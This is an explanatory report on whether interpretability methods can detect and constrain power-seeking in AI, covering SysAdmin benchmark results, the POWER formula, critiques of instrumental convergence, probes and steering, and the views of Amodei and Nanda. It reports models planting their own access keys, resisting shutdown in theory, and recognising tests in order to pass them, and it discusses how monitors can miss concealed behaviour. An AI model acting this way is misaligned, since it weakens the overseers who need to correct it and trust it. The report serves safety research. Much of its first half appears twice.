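# How mature interpretability methods are for detecting and constraining power-seeking in AI

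## Power-seeking and what it means to look for it inside a model

An artificial intelligence system seeks power when it acts to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what its task or authorisation covers. Researchers worry that a capable system that kept doing this could escape its supervisors' control. Most tests for power-seeking put a model in some situation and examine what it writes and does. Interpretability is instead the study of a model's internal workings. Its methods read, and sometimes change, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Researchers hope to find traces of a plan or motive in these numbers even when the output looks harmless.

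Whether the methods can do this for power-seeking depends partly on what they are meant to find, because the term has at least three meanings.

### Acts, reasoning and dispositions

System administration supplies concrete cases. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven frontier language models the job of running a Linux machine and looked for behaviour that went past the minimum each task needed. One task is to make the machine's remote-login service accept only key-based logins. A model that does this has finished. A model that also adds its own key to the administrator's list of authorised keys has kept a way back in that nobody asked for. The benchmark sorts such behaviour into self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Over 2,800 tasks, and after a correction for grading errors, the estimated rate of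 power-seeking ran from 0 to about 5 percent per model. (That is no ceiling on what agents do elsewhere: in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.)

Anyone who reads the command log can see that the key was added, but it is hard to decide whether the task required it. Azarm and colleagues used language models as judges and observe that the judges face the same ambiguity about what a task needs as the models under test. The judges also flagged too much, so the researchers had to rework the judges' instructions. Looking inside the model would not have helped much to resolve the ambiguity, since the scope of a task is not determined by the model's internals.

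The model may choose power as a means, adding the extra key because it has worked out that standing access will make later tasks easier. Or it may be reproducing a setup recipe that includes the key. The log looks the same either way. The reasoning can also occur without the act, if the model considers keeping access and then drops the idea. Detecting this reasoning is the most obvious use for internal methods.

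A disposition to seek power is a lasting tendency that carries over from one task to the next and may lie dormant through most of them. Dispositions also come in degrees, and a detector can correctly identify one but misjudge its strength. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example from a related drive, the pursuit of whatever a grader rewards. One way to measure that drive is to use the prompt to change what the model believes about its grader, and see whether its behaviour follows. This worked when the researchers had planted a known preference, but it failed to rank successive versions of a model from a training run of OpenAI's o3 by how strongly they had the drive. A variant that changed the beliefs by further training on synthetic documents did recover the expected ranking, in which later versions seek reward more strongly. A developer needs this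 kind of measure, rather than a yes-or-no detector, to know whether training is making a model worse.

### Instrumental convergence

The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power when their developers never asked them to distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with so many terminal goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and its examples of such goals include acquiring tools and resources and persuading other agents.

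Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that power would raise the chance of reaching many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his other values weigh against it. He adds that arguments for existential catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

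Thorstad uses his distinction to criticize the argument for catastrophe, but it matters just as much for detection. A competent model should know that administrator access is useful, as any competent system administrator does. Finding a representation of "access would help here" inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is seeking access.

A model could also come to value power as an end, not just a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's terminal goals with their instrumental ones, because people reward what they believe will help. A model that learned from such rewards could come to value resources for their own sake. Inside the model, power sought as a means should probably show up in planning when a particular goal calls for it, whereas power valued as an end should show up across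 unrelated tasks.

### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the convergence argument into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states, a set of actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward available. They define the power of a state as

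$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

where

- $s$ is the state in question, for instance "running with administrator access";
- $R$ is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal, and $R(s)$ is the reward it assigns to $s$;
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so an agent with $\gamma$ near 1 is patient;
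- $V^*(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for $R$ collects starting from $s$, including $R(s)$ itself;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without it, a reward of 1 on every step from the next one onward would add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the total 1. POWER is thus the reward per step that an agent could secure from $s$ onward, averaged over many possible goals. One action seeks more power than another when it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

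The definition refers only to where an action leads, so it formalises the act of seeking power but not the agent's internal reasoning or disposition.

An agent might have to choose between shutting down and staying on. If it shuts down, it enters one final state and stays there. If it stays on, it reaches a junction from which it can go to any of three other final states, A, B or C, and stay there. Each of the four final states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient agent will spend nearly all its time in a final state, so rewards along the way hardly matter and it should head for the final state with the highest reward. Staying on gives access to three of the four, so it is the best choice with probability 3/4.

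If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has POWER 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (That this equals the probability above is a quirk of the uniform distribution; one number is an average reward and the other a chance.)

Drawing rewards independently makes the calculation easier, but Turner and colleagues don't need that assumption. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward lands on A, B or C. Their theorems generalise this count. If the long-run outcomes available along one branch contain a relabelled copy of those along another, and the branches don't overlap, then for any reward function at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the branch with more options as favour the other. Since models of an environment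 often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for an agent that maximises its average reward.

### Why the theorem does not show that a trained network seeks power

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues concede that policies learned through training are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They also concede that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, which their model does not allow for. They expected the main conclusions to carry over but did not prove this.

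A deeper problem is that a network trained with reward may not contain a copy of the reward function, or maximise anything. Reward is a signal that adjusts the network's parameters during training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, and it treats as an open empirical question whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

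Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so a fact about shuffled versions of those values tells us little about what it will do, and developers do not pick goals at random. He also shows that the count is easy to reverse. Adapted to the example above, his construction replaces the single shutdown state with, say, four harmless dormant states that the agent can never leave. Staying on is now best with probability 3/7, about 43 percent, though the agent itself has not changed. One could reply that any sensible agent would value the dormant states alike and so treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it gives up the method of counting states on which the original result rests.

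Later work closes part of the gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the requirement of optimality and shows that power-seeking tendencies arise in many decision rules that can be redirected from one target to another. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received, and prove that it will probably avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Their result depends heavily on this assumption. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the core of the convergence thesis, and finds that the thesis is more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

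So the theory gives a reason to look for power-seeking in trained networks, but it doesn't establish whether any particular network seeks power. There is also a practical reason to look inside them. Developers can penalise the power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may reward power-seeking that is discreet or happens where monitoring is thin, because power often leads to outcomes that earn reward. Tests that only measure behaviour would then show less power-seeking even though the problem remained.

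### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, using that list and the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Training fixes the arithmetic in the layers, but the activations change with the input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model is computing about its current situation.

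A direction is another list of the same length, which researchers take to stand for a concept or trait. They measure how strongly an activation points in that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activation (2, 0, 1) scores 2.0 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the activation (0, 3, −1) scores −0.8. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, then subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. Probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many learned features) are more elaborate ways to find directions. Researchers can also change what a model does by adding or removing a direction while it runs, which is called steering.

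The quality of a direction is limited by the contrast used to produce it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt set labelled "power-seeking-inclination", which asks a model about its interest in influence and control and instructs it to answer either as someone who wants as much power as possible or as someone who values humility and distrusts power. The difference between the two sets of activations could capture an inclination to seek power, but it could equally capture how the model writes when told to play an ambitious character, and the exercise does not involve actually gaining access to anything.

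### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the wider family of methods for explaining a model's output. It includes input attributions, the model's own explanations, and methods that examine the model's internals. The differences between these methods matter a good deal when the question is about a model's goals.

Input attributions score the parts of the input by their effect on the output. A saliency map typically does this by measuring how much the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the parts of the input in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Suppose an agent's prompt contains a warning that it faces termination if it fails too many tests, and a note that it has administrator rights. The agent adds its own login key with probability 0.8 when it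 sees both, 0.3 with the warning alone, 0.2 with the note alone and 0.1 with neither. The warning raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so it scores the average, 0.4. The same calculation gives the note a score of 0.3.

This is useful because it shows the tester that the threat matters. But two agents could have exactly these probabilities and different goals. One adds the key to survive. The other takes the warning as a sign that the tests are important, and adds the key so that it can repair failures quickly. Their scores are identical because attributions describe the relation between input and output, and a goal is part of what happens in between.

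The model's own account includes its answers to questions about itself and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions. It can contain a plainly stated goal, which no attribution can. But the model may leave out the part that matters or give reasons that did not affect what it did. Azarm and colleagues, who call the validity of such reasoning an open research question, collected written thoughts with every command and searched them for signs that the models knew they were being tested. Such a search finds only what the models wrote down.

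This report uses "interpretability" only for methods that read a model's activations directly and so do not depend on the model to report on itself.

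## Power-seeking and what it means to look for it inside a model

An AI system seeks power when it acts to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what its task or authorisation covers. Researchers worry that a capable system that kept doing this could escape its supervisors' control. Most tests for power-seeking put a model in a situation and examine what it writes and does. Interpretability is instead the study of a model's internal workings. Its methods read, and sometimes change, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Researchers hope that a plan or motive leaves a trace in these numbers even when the output looks harmless.

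Whether the methods can do this for power-seeking depends partly on what exactly they should find, and the word covers at least three things.

### Acts, reasoning and dispositions

System administration supplies concrete cases. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven frontier language models the job of running a Linux machine and looked for behaviour that went past the minimum each task needed. One task is to make the machine's remote-login service accept only key-based logins. A model that does this has finished. A model that also adds its own key to the administrator's list of authorised keys has kept a way back in that nobody asked for. The benchmark sorts such behaviour into self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. Over 2,800 tasks, and after a correction for grading errors, the estimated rate of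 power-seeking ran from 0 to about 5 percent per model. (That is no ceiling on what agents do elsewhere: in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.)

Anyone who reads the command log can see the key being added, but it is harder to decide whether the task required it. Azarm and colleagues used language models as judges and observe that the judges face the same ambiguity about what a task needs as the models under test. The judges also flagged too much, so the researchers had to rework the judges' instructions. Looking inside the model would not have helped much in deciding what the task required, because that depends on the task.

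The act may result from reasoning that chooses power as a means. Before writing the command, the model may work out that standing access will make later tasks easier, or it may simply reproduce a setup recipe that happens to include the extra key. The log looks the same in both cases. The reasoning can also occur without the act, if the model considers keeping access and then drops the idea. Detecting this reasoning is the most obvious potential use of internal methods.

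A power-seeking disposition is a lasting tendency to want power, which carries over from one task to the next and may lie dormant through most of them. Such dispositions vary in strength, and a detector can correctly identify one but misjudge how strong it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example from a related drive, the pursuit of whatever a grader rewards. One way to measure that drive is to use the prompt to change what the model believes about its grader, then see whether its behaviour follows. This worked when the researchers had planted a known preference, but it failed to rank successive versions of a model from a training run of OpenAI's o3 by the strength of the drive. A variant that changed the beliefs by further training on synthetic documents did recover the expected ranking, in which later versions seek reward more strongly. To tell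 whether training is making a model worse, a developer needs to measure a disposition's strength as well as detect its presence.

### Instrumental convergence

AI systems might seek power even if their developers never asked them to. The usual argument for this starts from the difference between terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with so many terminal goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists acquiring tools and resources, and persuading other agents, among the examples, and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

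Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the thesis conflates the claim that power would raise the chance of reaching many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because his other values weigh against it. He adds that arguments for existential catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

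Thorstad uses his distinction to criticize the argument for catastrophe, but it matters just as much for detection. A competent system administrator knows that administrator access is useful, and a competent model should represent that fact too. Finding a representation of "access would help here" inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is seeking access.

Power can also become an end in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's terminal goals with their instrumental ones, because people's beliefs about what is useful distort the rewards they set. A model that learned from such rewards could come to value resources as an end. Inside the model, power sought as a means should probably show up in planning, when it would help with a particular goal, while power valued as an end should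 show up across unrelated tasks.

### The POWER formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the convergence argument into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states, a set of actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward available. They define the power of a state as

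$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

where

- $s$ is the state in question, for instance "running with administrator access";
- $R$ is a reward function, which stands for one possible goal, and $R(s)$ is the reward it assigns to $s$;
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount rate, between 0 and 1: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so an agent with $\gamma$ near 1 is patient;
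- $V^*(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for $R$ collects starting from $s$, including $R(s)$ itself;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Without it, a reward of 1 on every step from the next one onward would add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes that total 1. POWER is thus roughly the reward per step that an agent could secure from $s$ onward, averaged over many possible goals. One action seeks more power than another when the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER.

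The definition depends only on where an action leads, not on anything inside the agent, such as its reasoning or disposition.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down puts it in a final state, where it stays. Staying on takes it to a junction, from which it can go to any of three other final states, A, B or C, and stay there. The four final states have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. A patient agent will spend nearly all its time in a final state, so rewards along the way hardly matter and it should head for the final state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

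If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has POWER 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (That this equals the probability above is a quirk of the uniform distribution; one number is an average reward and the other a chance.)

Drawing the rewards independently simplifies the calculation, but Turner and colleagues' results don't require it. Any four different rewards can be arranged over the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward lands on A, B or C. Their theorems generalise this kind of count. Under some conditions on how outcomes overlap, if the long-run outcomes along one branch contain a relabelled copy of those along another, at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function favour the branch with more options as favour the other. Models of an environment often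 represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so under most reward functions, avoiding shutdown is optimal for an agent that maximises its average reward.

### Why the theorem does not show that a trained network seeks power

The theorem concerns optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues concede that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They also concede that their model assumes the agent can observe its whole situation, which is not true of most real tasks. They expected the main conclusions to carry over but did not prove it.

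A deeper problem is that a network trained with reward may not contain a copy of the reward function, or maximise anything. Reward is a signal that adjusts the network's parameters during training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, and it leaves open the empirical question of whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

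Thorstad objects to the counting. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so a fact about shuffled versions of those values tells us little about what it will do. Developers do not choose goals at random. He also shows that the count is easy to reverse. Adapted to the example above, his construction replaces the single shutdown state with, say, four harmless dormant states that an agent can never leave once it enters them. Staying on is now best with probability 3/7, about 43 percent, although the agent itself has not changed. One could reply that any sensible agent would value the dormant states equally and so treat them as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that reply, but it gives up the counting method on which the original result rests.

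Later work closes part of the gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the requirement of optimality and finds power-seeking tendencies in many decision rules that can be redirected from one target to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received, assume the agent has learned one of them, and prove that it will probably avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. The result depends heavily on the assumption about what the agent has learned. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the core of the convergence thesis and argues that the thesis is more likely to predict agents' behavior when they have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

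So the theory gives a reason to look for power-seeking in trained networks, but it doesn't show that any particular network seeks power. Looking inside networks is also useful in practice because behavioural tests alone may miss power-seeking. Developers can penalise the power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that, since power often leads to outcomes that earn reward, this may end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or happens where monitoring is thin. Results on behavioural tests would then improve while the problem remained.

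### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using that list and the lists at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list at one layer and one position. Training fixes the arithmetic that the layers perform, but the activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model is computing about a particular input.

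A direction is another list of the same length, which researchers take to stand for a concept or trait. They measure how strongly an activation points in that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three numbers instead of thousands, the activation (2, 0, 1) scores 2.0 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the activation (0, 3, −1) scores −0.8. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, then subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Probes (small classifiers trained on activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many learned features) are more elaborate ways to find directions like these. Researchers can also change what the model does by adding or removing a direction while it runs, which is called steering.

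A direction can be no better than the contrast used to find it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt set labelled "power-seeking-inclination". Its questions are about the model's interest in influence and control, and each comes with an instruction to answer either as someone who wants as much power as possible or as someone who values humility and distrusts power. Nobody gains access to anything in the exercise. The difference between the two sets of activations could capture an inclination to seek power, but it could equally capture how the model writes when told to play an ambitious character.

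### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the broader family of methods that give reasons for a model's output, including input attributions, the model's own explanations, and methods that read its internals. The differences between these methods matter a good deal when we want to know about a model's goals.

Input attribution methods score each part of the input by its effect on the output. A saliency map typically does this by measuring how much the output would shift if each part changed slightly. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It adds the parts of the input in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Suppose an agent's prompt contains a warning that it will be terminated if it fails too many tests, and a note that it has administrator rights. The agent adds its own login key with probability 0.8 when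 the prompt contains both, 0.3 with the warning alone, 0.2 with the note alone and 0.1 with neither. The warning raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.6 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 0.4. The same calculation gives the note a score of 0.3.

This usefully shows the tester that the threat affects what the agent does. But two agents could have exactly these probabilities and different goals. One might add the key in order to survive, while the other takes the warning as a sign that the tests are important and adds the key so that it can repair failures quickly. Their attribution scores would be identical, because attributions describe how the output relates to the input, and a goal is part of the processing in between.

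The model's own account includes its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions, and its answers to questions about itself. Unlike an attribution, this account can state a goal in plain words. But the model may leave out the part that matters, or write reasons that had no bearing on what it did. Azarm and colleagues collected the thoughts that models wrote with every command and searched them for signs that the models knew they were under test, a search that could find only what the models put into words. They also call the validity of such reasoning an open research question.

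Interpretability methods examine a model's activations directly, so they do not depend on what the model reports. A probe learns a statistical link between activations and the labels on its training examples, and inferring intent from that link takes further evidence. Azarm and colleagues therefore overstate what probes can do when they describe them as "essentially a lie detector tool" for finding a model's true intent.

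### Five tests of maturity

A method for detecting or constraining power-seeking is mature to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. The method finds the concept. It responds to power-seeking itself, and not to something that tends to come along with it, such as technical vocabulary about administrator rights or the voice of a fictional villain.

2. It tells intent from mention. A model that summarises a security manual, or refuses a request to disable logging, has to represent the very acts that a power-seeking model would plan. A detector that fires on all of these has found a topic.

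3. Its users know its error rates on new cases, meaning models and situations that played no part in building it. Small rates matter here because power-seeking is rare. Suppose it occurs in one task in a hundred, which is within the range in *SysAdmin*, and a detector catches 90 percent of it while wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks it flags 90 real cases and 495 harmless ones, so about 85 percent of its alarms are false.

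4. It adds to what transcripts show. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly prompted models to seek power, as a check on their measurements, their transcript-based grading caught every case. Internal methods are not needed for power-seeking that open. They earn their cost on cases that a careful reader of the transcript would miss or misjudge.

5. Acting on it changes behaviour without wide damage. A system administrator sometimes has to raise its own privileges to do its job. An intervention that stops an agent from planting its own key, and also stops it from using the access its task requires, has mostly made the agent worse at administration.

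## Three views of what interpretability can deliver

Researchers disagree about how many of these tests interpretability methods will pass. Some expect to find most of a model's serious problems before release by inspecting its internals. Others expect interpretability to be a useful layer of defence that nobody should trust on its own. A third group would put the effort elsewhere, or doubts that evidence from inside a model will persuade the people who have to act on it. Advocates of all these views published arguments for them within a few weeks of one another in spring 2025, and two of the laboratories involved have since changed course.

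### Inspecting a model before release

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the optimistic case in April 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He starts from the fact that nobody programs a language model's behaviour line by line. Developers set up a training process, but they can't predict the details of what it produces, just as a gardener can't predict the exact shape of a plant. Training could therefore give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power, which Amodei calls a major concern.

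Behavioural tests are a poor defence against a deceptive model, because it would fake the behaviour they measure. Amodei compares them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. In 2025 he knew of experiments in which models lied after researchers had guided their training in a somewhat artificial way, and of real-world behaviour that looked vaguely like cheating on a test. He knew of no evidence for a general intent to deceive in order to gain power. No single transcript can settle whether a model has such a disposition, and Amodei thought that seeing inside the models could help a lot with that question in particular.

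Amodei writes that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he makes a separate, personal forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". He gives no error rate for either the goal or the forecast.

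The checkup he envisions would look for power-seeking, tendencies to lie, weaknesses that let users bypass the model's safeguards, and other problems. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor might image a patient before and after treatment.

Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment. In machine learning, a test set is a group of examples that developers keep out of training so that they can measure the model accurately. In a footnote, he therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model directly on the output of interpretability tools, because this would destroy the tools' independence as a check. He also advises against consulting the tools too often during one production run, since every change that developers make in response leaks a little information about the test into training.

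The second piece of advice matters because each new scan is another chance to miss the problem. Suppose a model seeks power, retraining never fixes this, and a scan has a 10 percent chance of missing it in each new version. If the misses are independent, a developer who retrains until a scan comes back clean has about a 65 percent chance of getting a clean scan within ten attempts, even though the model still seeks power.

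Amodei's optimism rested on recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another in steps. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to "Austin". In one exercise, several teams identified a flaw planted in a model, some of them using interpretability tools.

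He acknowledged that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so those 30 million features would be 3 percent of the total or less. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, and had done so by hand. Tracing how a model recalls the capital of Texas is also much simpler than tracing a motive.

Later tools have given this view better support than it had in 2025. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. That belief is not power-seeking, but the audit found something that the transcripts left out, which is what Amodei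 hoped inspections before release would do.

### One layer of defence among several

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal mechanisms. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he gave up both beliefs.

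Nanda still finds the basic argument for looking inside simple and compelling. A deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its thoughts seems much harder. He objects that people who reason this way make "an isolated demand for rigor", because they notice that behaviour can mislead but don't ask whether evidence from inside the model can mislead too. Nanda thinks it can, even if the model hides nothing. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Even the best tools for separating these concepts leave errors.

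Nanda takes high reliability to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he offers the figure tentatively. He is considering superintelligent systems, far smarter than the people checking them. He doubts that behavioural methods can reach that standard either, partly because he thinks it is rarely plausible to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He adds that he is "not that confident" in such a strong claim about future research, and that he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might find.

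The discussion under his post also points out that showing a model lacks some tendency is much harder than catching the tendency at work. If researchers search for a plan to keep access and find nothing, the plan may be absent or they may have looked in the wrong place. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get around this by running only that part, which would exclude anything the rest might hide. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it set out to explain.

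Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences, to which interpretability contributes a "de-correlated signal", meaning that it should fail on different cases from the other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 20 percent of power-seeking and a probe misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 8 percent. If the probe catches only cases that the monitor also catches, the two together still miss 20 percent. A mediocre probe that catches some of what the monitor misses can therefore be more useful than a more accurate probe that doesn't.

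Stacking layers is unlikely to reach 99.9 percent. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need five layers that each miss 20 percent and fail independently. Independence is hard to achieve when a single capable model is trying to get past every layer, and each new layer also adds false alarms.

In 2025 Nanda thought that monitoring a model's chain of thought was an easier gain than interpretability, which was probably not his first choice for the portfolio. He also liked several tricks that need no access to activations, such as editing the written reasoning so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded that it is not being tested, or putting the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate and comparing their answers. Among internal methods he prefers simple ones. He told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds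 boring but effective. Robert Wiblin, introducing a conversation with him, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

His team made this official in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They were disappointed by their own progress and by other people's. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that act as agents in complex environments and reason at length, which was the behaviour that now mattered. A full account of that behaviour would have to cover every tool call and every randomly sampled word.

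The team instead works on what it calls proxy tasks, which are problems with checkable answers on today's models. Researchers choose a task because solving it would be evidence of progress towards a more distant goal. If that goal were to catch a future agent that plans to keep access it should give up, the proxy task might be to find a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current model. The team tries the simplest methods first and uses elaborate ones only when those fail. By this standard, sparse autoencoders did not justify the effort the field had put into them, and the team deprioritised them.

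Their main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from one contrasting pair of prompts and didn't need a deep understanding of the model to use it. Nanda and colleagues concede that a core difficulty with such experiments is verifying that the change in behaviour comes from the lost awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

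They also warn that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A detector for power-seeking could fail in the same way if it were built from models that openly state their ambitions.

Some researchers think this search for measurable payoff is a mistake. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team leaves room for curiosity but aims to limit each exploration to two weeks, after which the researchers have to find a task that tests what they think they learned. The team describes full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and does not ask others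 to stop pursuing it.

### Spending the effort elsewhere

Doubts about interpretability as a whole are older than these changes of plan. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a response to a list of twenty ways the field might help, claims that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. This is especially true, according to the post, for models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

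*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect to explain an AI from its neurons and circuits upwards, just as meteorologists do not follow individual molecules. On this view, large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone.

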